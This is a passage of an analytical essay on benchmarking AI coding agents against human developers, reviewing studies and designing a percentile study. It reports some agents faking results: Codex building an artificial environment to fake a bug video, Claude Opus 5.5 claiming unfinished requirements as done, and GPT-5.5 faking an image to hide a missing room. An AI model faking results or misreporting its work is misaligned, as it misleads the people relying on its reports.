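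METR's staff were not maintainers of those projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards. The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed the first weakness by having four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

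The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.

After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Models' scores were 24 points lower on average under maintainer review than under automatic grading, or 35 points lower without the correction. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem. METR also saw signs that models were improving more slowly under maintainer review, but this finding is weak because it largely disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available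 at release.

The 68% figure comes from finished work that the original developers could revise after feedback, whereas each model submitted once, without feedback. METR therefore warns against using the results to compare people with AI. Ranking the models against human programmers would require first submissions from many developers on the same issues, and maintainers would probably accept fewer than 68% of those.

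Evaluators can also write broader standards into the benchmark itself. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents act like very senior engineers, and more than half of its required criteria concern something other than whether the code works. An agent can write a working program and still fail because it overstated what it had done or did not point out a risk. This is closer to how a manager would judge an engineer, but each added requirement makes a perfect result rarer for humans as well as agents, so the lack of human scores matters even more.

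### An agent among colleagues

SWE-bench gives the agent a written issue and one project to change. At work, a developer may have to find out what to change, and the change may affect several projects. *WideSWE* (2026) has 120 tasks that each require coordinated changes across repositories. The best of the seven set-ups it evaluated completed 42.5%. Agents missed some necessary changes and left others unfinished even after recognising they were needed.

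*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated software companies. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, across 11 programming languages. In each assignment, the agent has 26 simulated colleagues who know different things about the work. The agent starts with a handover note of about 200 words and has eight hours (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). It has to piece together the requirements from chats, documents, old changes and, on average, six of the colleagues, and some of this information conflicts. The agent then writes the code, tests it and leaves a note about its finished work.

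| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the other nine | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass, which partly explains the gap between the two columns. If failures were independent, a developer who met each of ten requirements 90% of the time would meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

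When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests each passed rose by about 16 percentage points. Neither completed more assignments, so lack of information was not the main obstacle to finishing them.

A closer analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 found problems at several stages. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. It also left out requirements it already knew about, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement. In its final notes, it reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. These inaccurate reports would matter to an employer even if the code were otherwise good, because somebody would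 have to check every item.

The test conditions still differ greatly from those in a real company. GPT-5.6 Terra, another language model, played all 26 colleagues, and the study did not test whether real people would answer differently. A real colleague might remember an unanswered question and reply later. A new employee also gets weeks to learn a project, while the agent has to start work immediately.

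The abstract and press coverage of *SWE-CoWork* give no results for human developers, so the agents' completion rate of under 8% can't be used to rank them against programmers. It does show that the agents usually couldn't complete these assignments unaided, which may be all a manager needs to know before assigning one to an agent.

The lack of human scores also affects how we should read the falling scores on newer benchmarks.

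| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve one described issue | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Make a longer change | 80.3% |
| WideSWE | Coordinate changes across repositories | 42.5% |
| SWE-CoWork | Find out the requirements and deliver the whole change | 7.9% |

Tasks closer to real work are probably harder for people too, so agents' lower scores on them don't show that agents fall further behind people. If typical developers scored 90%, 70%, 20% and 2% on the four benchmarks under the same conditions, the agents would be behind on the first and ahead on the other three.

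Success in a simulated workplace also varies widely with the model and the kind of work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on nine-hour office days with 15 simulated colleagues. The work was general company business rather than programming. Claude Fable 5.2 got through 69.6% of the days without missing a required duty or doing anything prohibited, but 13 of the models did so on fewer than 20%.

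### What happens outside the score

Some parts of the job are hard to include in any test that ends when the agent submits its code. Developers maintain a program for years, and a design that passes the tests may make later changes difficult. People also learn from working together. Monperrus cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that code review rarely catches deep faults, and that its main value is spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. A benchmark that scored reviewers by the number of bugs they found would miss most of that value.

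Coding benchmarks also don't measure how far a developer can trust an agent. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after one particular change. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video showed an artificial environment Codex had built to fake the result. The next change Codex named was the right one.

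A test that checked only the final answer would have given Codex full marks. Luu says a person who behaved as Codex did would be fired immediately, yet found the agent a huge time saver and began using agents more. This is one person's experience with a 2025 model. Luu could check the agent's claims and discard the false ones, but an employer who relied on the agent as an independent engineer would have been misled.

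### Do benchmarks make agents look worse than they are?

There is also good reason to think these tests understate what agents can do. The audits found that the tests rejected many correct solutions, and newer benchmarks may have the same fault. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies it. If 1% of tests were unfair and each assignment had 50 tests, about 40% of assignments would contain at least one unfair test. On SWE-bench Verified, though, METR found few good solutions among the rejected ones. Maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 issues and would have accepted a change for only one of them. Unfair tests are also unlikely to explain all 255 requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly reported as finished.

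The harness can also lower a model's score. *OpenCollab* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro in several harnesses, and its score ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 64.8% in OpenHands. Claude Code was also the most expensive, averaging $2.54 per task, compared with $0.73 for the cheapest harness. A seven-point difference could change an agent's percentile considerably if many developers scored in that range. It would not close a gap like the one between passing 63% of the tests and completing 8% of the assignments, although a harness designed to track open questions might help more than a general one.

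Both METR studies used simple harnesses and gave the agent a single attempt without feedback. METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the style problems, and does not present the rejections as a limit on what models can do. The results are also old for this field, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model the maintainers reviewed, came out more than a year before December 2026. Newer models may well have improved on the rejection rate of one half, but the finding that tests miss important faults should hold for longer.

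People might score badly on these benchmarks too, which matters most when ranking an agent by percentile. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once merged, and some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible for anyone. On *SWE-CoWork*, the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, spread over 60 files. Writing that much in eight hours would take about six lines a minute, without stopping to read, ask questions or test. Most developers working without AI would probably complete none of the assignments in that time, so an agent that completed eight assignments would rank near the top. If the same developers had several weeks for each assignment, many might complete most of them, and the agent's eight-hour result would rank near the bottom.

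## What do results from paid and in-house work show?

With paid work, graders can often compare the agent's result with a professional's finished version of the same job, made for the same client. SWE-bench and SWE-CoWork lack such a version. One human result is too few to rank an agent on a single task, but over many tasks the agent's win rate can serve as a percentile.

### When a win rate is a percentile

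Suppose ten developers could do a job, and seven of them would do it worse than the agent. If an evaluator picks one of the ten at random, the agent has a 70% chance of winning the comparison, and 70 is also its percentile on that job. In general:

**chance of beating a randomly drawn professional on a task = agent's percentile on that task ÷ 100**

Averaging both sides over all the tasks gives:

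**win rate = average percentile ÷ 100**

An evaluator therefore needs only one professional per task, as long as chance decides which one.

An agent's average percentile across tasks can differ from its percentile on the whole test. An agent that beats everyone on half of the tasks and nobody on the other half averages the 50th percentile, and so does an agent that is in the middle on every task. The average understates the rank of a consistently strong agent, because people's good and bad luck evens out over a long test. With the variances from the Personal Software Process course, an agent at the 84th percentile on every task would be at about the 90th on a long series of them.

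The formula fails if the evaluator picks the human work for its quality. To win against the best of three professionals, the agent has to beat all three. An agent at the 80th percentile on every task would do so only 51% of the time (0.8³), so it would look average if its win rate were read as a percentile. Discarding failed human work also makes the agent's rank look too low. If 30 of every 100 professionals would fail a job, an agent that beats 40% of the other 70 also beats the 30 who failed, which puts it at the 58th percentile of all 100 rather than the 40th.

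Counting ties as wins gives an agent a figure higher than its percentile, since a percentile counts only people who did worse. An agent that wins 20% of comparisons and ties 40% has an average percentile of 20, but a "win or tie" rate of 60%.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on freelance projects, most of which a client had already paid for. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The final set has 240 projects, including a few from other sources. Each consists of a brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

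The agent works from the brief and the files, without getting human help or asking questions. Three graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent or model at the time | Automation rate |
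|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It is based on 240 projects, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

None of these rates is a percentile, and Fable 5.2's average percentile among freelancers could be above or below 41. The freelancers chose which old projects to sell, and the researchers kept only work that a reasonable client would have accepted, so the human work is probably better than what a randomly chosen freelancer would have delivered. That makes the agent's rate too low as a percentile, while counting ties makes the rate too high. The graders also knew which version was the professional's, which could have biased them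 in either direction.

The index also contains little ordinary software development. Only three of its 23 categories come from Upwork's software group: web development, game development, and web and mobile design. Much of the rest is video, 3D modelling, graphic design and music. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end and desktop development because graders could not easily check it in a web browser, and they left out mobile development and software testing. If software made up a tenth of the projects, an agent could score 41.3% overall whether it completed every software project or none. Even the software projects test more than programming. Some web games worked but failed because their graphics looked amateurish.

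#### How much of the rise is real?

Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. In 2025, computer-use agents had one hour per project by default, and an average attempt cost $2.34. The set-up behind the mid-2026 result, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the first agent's work until it found the work acceptable or the budget ran out.

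Better models must explain much of the rest. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even though the index's developers had already lengthened the time limit and installed more software.

Grading becomes harder as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues reported that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every submission fails. Two graders who each approved 2.5% of submissions at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every approval and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 comparisons.

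Software has not been a good substitute for human graders. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge until its scores matched human grading of earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the bathroom wasn't there.

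### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the conditions for a percentile in one respect, because it hides from graders which work is human. It covers 44 occupations, including software developers, with at least 30 tasks for each. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience and supplied the human versions. Other members of the same occupation compared the human and model work, usually taking more than an hour per comparison. Some graders could probably still recognise a model by its style, and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

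OpenAI required its professionals to have at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management, and to pass an interview and a quiz. They averaged 14 years' experience. If these developers are better than the profession as a whole, an agent's win rate against them understates its rank among all developers. But experience predicted speed poorly on the Personal Software Process course, so these developers may not be much better than others at a seven-hour task, the average length in GDPval. They did, however, have the advantage of writing the tasks they were judged on.

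In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). A cheaper version of GPT-5.2 scored 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). Counting only wins widens the gap between the two versions from three points to ten.

Disagreement among graders also affects these rates. Two human experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If each comparison has a right answer and graders err independently, an individual grader is right about 82% of the time. An agent that deserved to win 90% of comparisons would be graded the winner in only about 76%, because grading errors turn more of a strong agent's wins into losses than losses into wins.

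These totals all combine 44 occupations, so they don't measure performance on software developers' tasks alone. The public set that OpenAI used for them has only five tasks per occupation. Each model completed each task three times, and three people graded each result, which makes 45 comparisons for software developers but still only five tasks. If a model won every comparison on three tasks and lost every one on the other two, its true win rate on software developers' tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at 95% confidence.

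The agents worked without human help, but the task writers had already done some of the work by putting everything relevant into the request. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less context. A developer's win rate against an agent on these tasks would therefore be weak evidence of who is better at finding out what a client needs.

### SWE-Lancer and the price of a task

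An earlier OpenAI benchmark, SWE-Lancer, consisted entirely of software work and scored models by the money they would have earned. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), the benchmark had more than 1,400 real Upwork tasks worth $1 million in total, and the leading models of early 2025 could not solve most of them.

Earning 40% of the money does not mean that a model outperformed 40% of freelancers, because no freelancer attempted the whole set of tasks. Each price is the amount a client paid for a solution and does not measure how many people could have provided one.

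A task's price did not predict whether the models would succeed, possibly because clients pay for human time, and work that takes people a long time is not necessarily hard for a model. The Remote Labor Index supports this explanation. Its prices correlate strongly with the hours that professionals worked (0.785 on logarithmic scales), yet the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on longer projects. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some coding in minutes that takes a person hours.

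This conflicts with METR's finding that longer tasks are harder for agents, although METR's tasks are mostly technical and the index's are not. SWE-Lancer is harder to reconcile with METR because its tasks were all software work. Freelance prices may be a noisier measure of working time than METR's timed attempts, since clients may also pay more when the work is urgent or few people apply.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

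Companies also have records of the work their employees give to agents. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

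These are real tasks with consequences, so they are better evidence of usefulness than most benchmarks. But they can't be used to rank the agents against people, because OpenAI gives no human success rate for them. A researcher given four hours per task might finish nearly all of them or only two-thirds. The agents would be behind in both cases, but by very different margins.

OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to give agents, so the mix of tasks can change from month to month. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and these rates stay the same. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents have not improved. Such a shift is plausible, since The Rundown AI noted in its coverage of OpenAI's September report that monitoring and troubleshooting had grown as a share of agents'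 work. Researchers may also give agents harder problems as they come to trust them, in which case the success rate would understate the agents' improvement.

In OpenAI's September report, agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The report's success-rate charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

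A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of about that length. Like the company data Naam examined, that horizon is far below what METR's tests suggest. The choice of tasks may partly explain the gap. Researchers may do the easiest ones themselves because explaining them would take longer.

### One engineer and half a million lines

The port of Bun shows what an agent can do with expert supervision. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, which its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising. That averages about 34 lines a minute around the clock. No programmer could write code that fast by hand, so on speed alone the result is beyond what any human can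 do.

However, many agents reached that speed working with Sumner, who probably knew the program better than anyone. Willison (2026) describes an elaborate process with trial runs and reviews in which agents looked for faults in the work. Nobody has tested how the same agents would have done under an engineer new to the project, or how long a human team with the same plan would have taken.

The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program specified what the new one had to do, and existing tests could check whether it did. In a note that bubbles.town reposted, Sumner said the new version passed those tests on every platform, ran at least as fast, and kept the same architecture and data structures. The agents therefore did not have to make most of the design decisions that a new program would require.

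Sumner chose the task and had an interest in the outcome. He joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Engineers are also more likely to write about a port that succeeded than one they abandoned. The Bun port is strong evidence that such a project is possible, but a single success can't show how often similar projects would work.

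### More code at 700 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) avoids relying on success stories by studying many firms. It uses records from 718 firms, covering about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted one. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

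| Measure | Change after firms adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 30% more |
| Saved changes to code | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more |
| Completed tasks and projects | No statistically significant change; an increase above 12% ruled out |

To check whether finished work had failed to rise because tasks had become larger, Chen and Stratton predicted how long an engineer would need for each one. The average did not change. They did find a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

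This result could occur even if the agents' code was as good as the developers' own. Suppose coding takes 40% of the work and agents let developers do it 30% faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A project that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 40 ÷ 1.3 = 91, so the firm can finish about 10% more, which is within the range the study allows. The extra revisions suggest that quality may have fallen too, but reviewers might also ask for more revisions when changes are larger.

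The study measures people working with AI, as METR's productivity trials do, so it doesn't show whether agents rank above or below the developers who use them. In this study, the firms' own employees chose the tasks and decided how much to supervise. The 30% is an average over everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including people who seldom used them, so an excellent agent that few employees use could produce the same figure as a mediocre one that everybody uses.

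## What study would support or refute a percentile claim?

Contests, hiring tests and benchmarks rank an agent among the people who happened to take part, on tasks chosen for another purpose. A study to test a percentile claim would draw both the people and the tasks at random. An example of such a claim is that "this agent is at the 95th percentile of professional back-end developers", who write the parts of software that run on servers, such as payment processing.

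### Drawing the developers

The organisers first have to decide who counts. One workable definition is everyone in a list of named countries who, on a given date, has a paid job in which at least half of the working time goes on server-side code. No register of these people exists, but the organisers can still get a random sample by drawing employers first. They give each employer a chance of selection proportional to its number of back-end developers, then draw the same number of developers from each chosen employer. Suppose they choose m employers and c developers from each, out of N developers in all. For someone at a firm with F back-end developers:

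**chance of selection = (m × F/N) × (c/F) = m × c/N**

F cancels out, so a developer at a bank with 5,000 developers has the same chance of being selected as one at a start-up with five. Freelancers would need a separate list.

Colleagues tend to have similar scores, so this sample is less informative than its size suggests. With four developers per firm and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' scores, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times what it would be if developers were sampled independently. The study would then need about 600 developers from 150 firms to match the precision of 460 independently sampled developers.

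Refusals to take part can add more uncertainty. If 60% of the chosen developers take part and the agent outscores 95% of them, it outscores 57% of everyone chosen, plus an unknown share of the missing 40%, so its percentile could be anywhere from 57 to 97. Nearly 95% of the chosen developers would have to take part before the lower figure reached 90. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, and the organisers can gauge it by checking whether people who agreed only after several reminders score differently from those who agreed at once. They should also ask employers to release staff during paid hours, because METR's trials showed that developers readily turn down work without AI.

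### Drawing the tasks

The sampled firms also supply the tasks. Their logs of tickets, code reviews and server failures record what back-end developers did over, say, the last three months. The organisers draw tasks from these logs at random, giving an eight-hour task eight times the chance of a one-hour task, so that the test reflects how developers spend their time. The draw should include abandoned work, because a list of finished tickets leaves out the hardest problems.

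Some of the sampled work cannot be turned into tests. Understanding AI notes that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and require dealing with other people, while benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check. If the organisers can convert only 70% of the sampled hours into tests, the percentile covers that 70%, and they should publish the share they converted.

Researchers also need to avoid drawing many tasks from the same project. METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and tasks in the same family tend to give similar results. Very easy tasks also add little information about the limits of an agent's abilities. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 METR tasks that take people up to four minutes.

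The tasks have to stay unpublished, and the agent's developer must agree not to store or train on them. The organisers should also ask whether the firm's staff have used the agent, since their use could already have sent the code to the developer. Burnell and colleagues recommend that an independent party audit both the tasks and the results.

### Setting the conditions

Suppose each task has a four-hour limit, including time spent reading the code. Everyone gets the same documents and development tools, submits one solution, and may question the same person, who plays the client. Nobody works on code from their own employer, because familiarity can make a developer many times faster. The organisers fix the agent's version and harness before anyone sees the tasks, then run the agent five times on each task and use the average score.

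The study also needs a limit on how much the agent can spend per task. At $150 an hour, four hours of a developer's time costs $600, so one option is to set the limit at $600. Publishing the agent's rank at limits of $10 and $100 as well would show how much the rank depends on computing power.

It is unclear from the claim whether the developers may use AI. A study could randomly assign half of them to work without it and rank the agent against each half separately. Each half would need to be large enough on its own, so the study would need twice as many developers.

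A percentile among AI-aided developers can be hard to interpret, as a recent Japanese contest shows. ISUCON is a back-end contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run faster. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026) explains that the 2026 contest did not restrict AI, and that the problem setters included more elements than usual because they expected contestants to use it. *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) reports that the winner let Claude Code run unattended for all eight hours, in a harness that had taken more than three months to prepare using past problems. The runner-up team also used Claude Code. In *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, ichyo (2026) describes mostly watching it work and occasionally asking a question, such as why one server was idle, which sometimes led to the next improvement. The team's score rose from 3,628 to 475,546.

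An agent working alone beat every team, but other teams were using agents too, and an expert had built the winner's harness for this contest. The off-the-shelf version of the agent might have finished much lower. An evaluator could easily test this by entering that version in the next contest without special preparation.

### Grading without names

Two experienced back-end developers from other firms would grade each solution against criteria the organisers wrote beforehand. The graders must not know whether a person or the agent produced each solution. Removing names may not be enough, because agents' work can have a recognisable style. *Agent or Human?* (2026) assembled 7.8 million commits (saved changes to code) to study how to detect agents' commits that carry no signature.

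The organisers can delete commit messages and run every solution through the same formatting program. Rewriting comments or names as well would hide differences in readability that graders ought to judge. Instead, they can ask graders to guess who wrote each solution. If the agent scores much better or worse when graders recognise it, their opinion of AI has probably affected the grades.

### How many developers?

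If the agent truly outscores a share p of the population and the study tests n randomly drawn developers, the standard error of the percentile is:

**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)**

With p = 0.95 and 100 developers, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentile points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 4.3 points. A 2-point margin requires 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96/0.02)² developers, or about 456. Halving the margin takes four times as many developers.

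Before the study starts, the organisers should publish what result would count against the claim. They might decide that any percentile above 92 is close enough to 95. The result would then support the claim if the whole confidence interval is above 92 and refute it if the whole interval is below 95. If 456 developers are drawn one by one, and we ignore errors from the choice of tasks, the claim would be supported if the agent outscored at least 430 of them and refuted if it outscored 422 or fewer. Any number in between would leave the claim undecided.

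Refuting a false percentile claim takes a much smaller study than supporting a true one. If an agent is at the 95th percentile, there is less than a 2% chance that four or more of 20 randomly drawn developers will match or beat it. A pilot study with 20 developers could therefore reject the claim if four or more did, which would happen about 89% of the time if the agent's true percentile were 70. But even if the agent outscored all 20, its true percentile could be as low as 86.

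#### When the agent outscores everyone

That last figure comes from a separate formula. The standard error is no use here, because with an observed share of 100% it comes out as zero. If the agent's true share is p, its chance of outscoring n randomly drawn people is pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

**one-sided 95% lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)**

| People outscored, with nobody ahead | Lower bound on the percentile |
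|---|---|
| 12 | 78 |
| 20 | 86 |
| 59 | 95 |
| 100 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 |

The formula behind this table requires each person to be a random draw from the population in the claim. Two published results don't meet that requirement. OpenAI's system beat 12 finalists at AtCoder, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched or beat the best two-hour result on a hiring test that about 1,000 people had taken in one version or another. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* lists finalists with their qualifying ranks. One of them, eijirou, was ranked second and had a rating of 3281. Beating 12 such people is much stronger evidence about contest problems than beating 12 random programmers, so the formula's bound for 12 wins, the 78th percentile, is far too low for contestants in general. The formula gives no valid bound for back-end developers' ordinary work.

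Job applicants don't meet the assumption because they chose to apply, and unsuccessful developers apply more often. The 99.7 in the last row would therefore apply only to similar applicants, and only if all 1,000 had taken the same version. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top human score as a threshold, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

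### Why more people can't make up for too few tasks

The tasks are a sample too. A different sample might have included more of the work the agent is bad at, and testing more people on the same tasks doesn't reduce this sampling error.

In *COMPASS*, Meaden and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with contest entrants, using an average of nearly 8,000 human submissions per problem. Its percentile still ranged from the 35th to the 98th across the first ten problems, with a mean of 71.5 and a standard deviation of about 21. If those ten were a random sample of problems, the 95% margin of error for the mean would be about 15 points, and almost none of it would come from the number of people. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 400 problems.

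For the back-end study, suppose the agent's standing varies from task to task with a standard deviation equal to that of developers' skill. Over k tasks, its average standing then has an error of 1/√k standard deviations. Near the 95th percentile of a bell curve, the percentile changes at a rate of about 10.3 points per standard deviation, so:

**total standard error = √((error from people)² + (10.3/√k)²)**

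| Tasks | Margin with 100 developers | With 456 developers | With unlimited developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±7.7 | ±6.7 | ±6.4 |
| 40 | ±5.3 | ±3.8 | ±3.2 |
| 100 | ±4.7 | ±2.8 | ±2.0 |
| 400 | ±4.4 | ±2.2 | ±1.0 |

With only ten tasks, testing the entire profession instead of 100 developers would narrow the margin of error by little more than a point. With 100 tasks and 456 developers, an agent truly at the 95th percentile would meet the rule for support only about half the time.

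Psychologists face the same problem when they test a sample of people on a sample of words or pictures. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) calculated the chance that an experiment on language production would detect a real effect. With 20 items, the chance stayed below 60% even with 96 participants. With 90 items, testing about 80 participants online was enough to reach an 80% chance.

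Attempting 100 four-hour tasks would take a developer ten weeks of full-time work. The organisers can instead give each person ten tasks, with overlapping selections, and use item response theory to put everyone on one scale. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares AI models with children, uses item response theory to score the children because its items vary widely in difficulty. It also checks whether the items that are hard for children are hard for the models. The back-end study would need a similar check. The agent should attempt all 100 tasks so that its score doesn't depend on which ones it got.

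Ten tasks per person is probably enough. If the tasks were as informative as those in the Personal Software Process course, random error in people's scores would make an agent at the 95th percentile appear at about the 94.5th. With three tasks per person, it would appear at about the 93rd.

### What would it cost?

The estimate below assumes 600 developers from 150 firms, 100 tasks, and $150 an hour for everyone. Two graders each spend an hour on every solution.

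| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 600 developers, ten four-hour tasks each | 24,000 | $3.6 million |
| Grading 6,000 human solutions and 500 from the agent | 13,000 | $1.95 million |
| Preparing 100 tasks, at 20 hours each | 2,000 | $0.3 million |
| Total | 39,000 | $5.85 million |

The developers' hours alone are nearly ten times the 2,529 hours that METR needed for its original human times. The total leaves out recruitment, legal work and the agent's computing costs, which could reach $300,000 at the $600 limit. Paying developers less might change who takes part, as METR (2026) believed happened in its second trial.

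A company that sells agents could afford this. Time may be the harder problem, because recruiting 150 firms could take many months and developers release new models faster than that. The organisers can keep the human solutions and the unused answers secret and run each new agent on the same tasks. Graders would then need to grade only the new agent's work and enough of the old human work to check that their standards hadn't changed.

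### Cheaper designs

#### Weighting volunteers

An evaluator can recruit volunteers and weight their results, but this costs precision. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers work at start-ups and 20 at large firms, while the true shares are the other way round. Each start-up developer gets a weight of 0.25 and each of the others a weight of 4. The effective sample size is:

**(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 100² ÷ 325 = 31**

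The evaluator has paid 100 people for the precision of 31.

Romero and colleagues tested a newer version of this idea. They gave language models one group's success rate on a test question, such as that of younger people, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the group's own rate as the prediction. On an international school test of mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. Predictions would be harder in a real application, because here each group was part of the population being predicted. An error of 12 points is too large to support a claim about the 95th percentile, and nobody knows whether programming tasks would behave more like the reasoning questions or the school test.

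#### Linking separate tests

Two companies that have tested different developers on different sets of tasks could combine their results if some tasks were in both sets. Suppose each company has fitted an item response model in which its own average developer has an ability of 0, and ten shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.2 on company A's scale and 0.8 on company B's. Because the tasks are the same, the higher difficulty at B means that B's developers are weaker on average. If both scales use the same unit, subtracting 0.6 from all of B's scores puts everyone on A's scale.

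Linking the two scales also introduces error. If the gap between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten shared tasks estimate it with a standard error of 0.5/√10 = 0.16. That adds about 1.6 percentile points to the standard error for anyone from company B near the 95th percentile. It is safest to estimate the link from human results alone and have the agent attempt all the tasks. Otherwise, the agent's unusual strengths and weaknesses on the shared tasks could distort the link.

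Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked tests through AI models instead of people, using 1,324 scores from 179 models to put 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the method predicted. Like other scales built only on AI systems, this one can't produce a human percentile.

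*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a human scale. It estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. On a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded human times, excluding those no model could solve, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded time.

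This method has a serious flaw for ranking an agent against people. If a task is easy for models but hard for people, *BRIDGE* will predict a short human time, hiding the models' advantage. It also predicts only one time per task, whereas a percentile depends on how much people differ. Liu and colleagues expect those differences to grow as tasks get longer.

#### Asking for estimates

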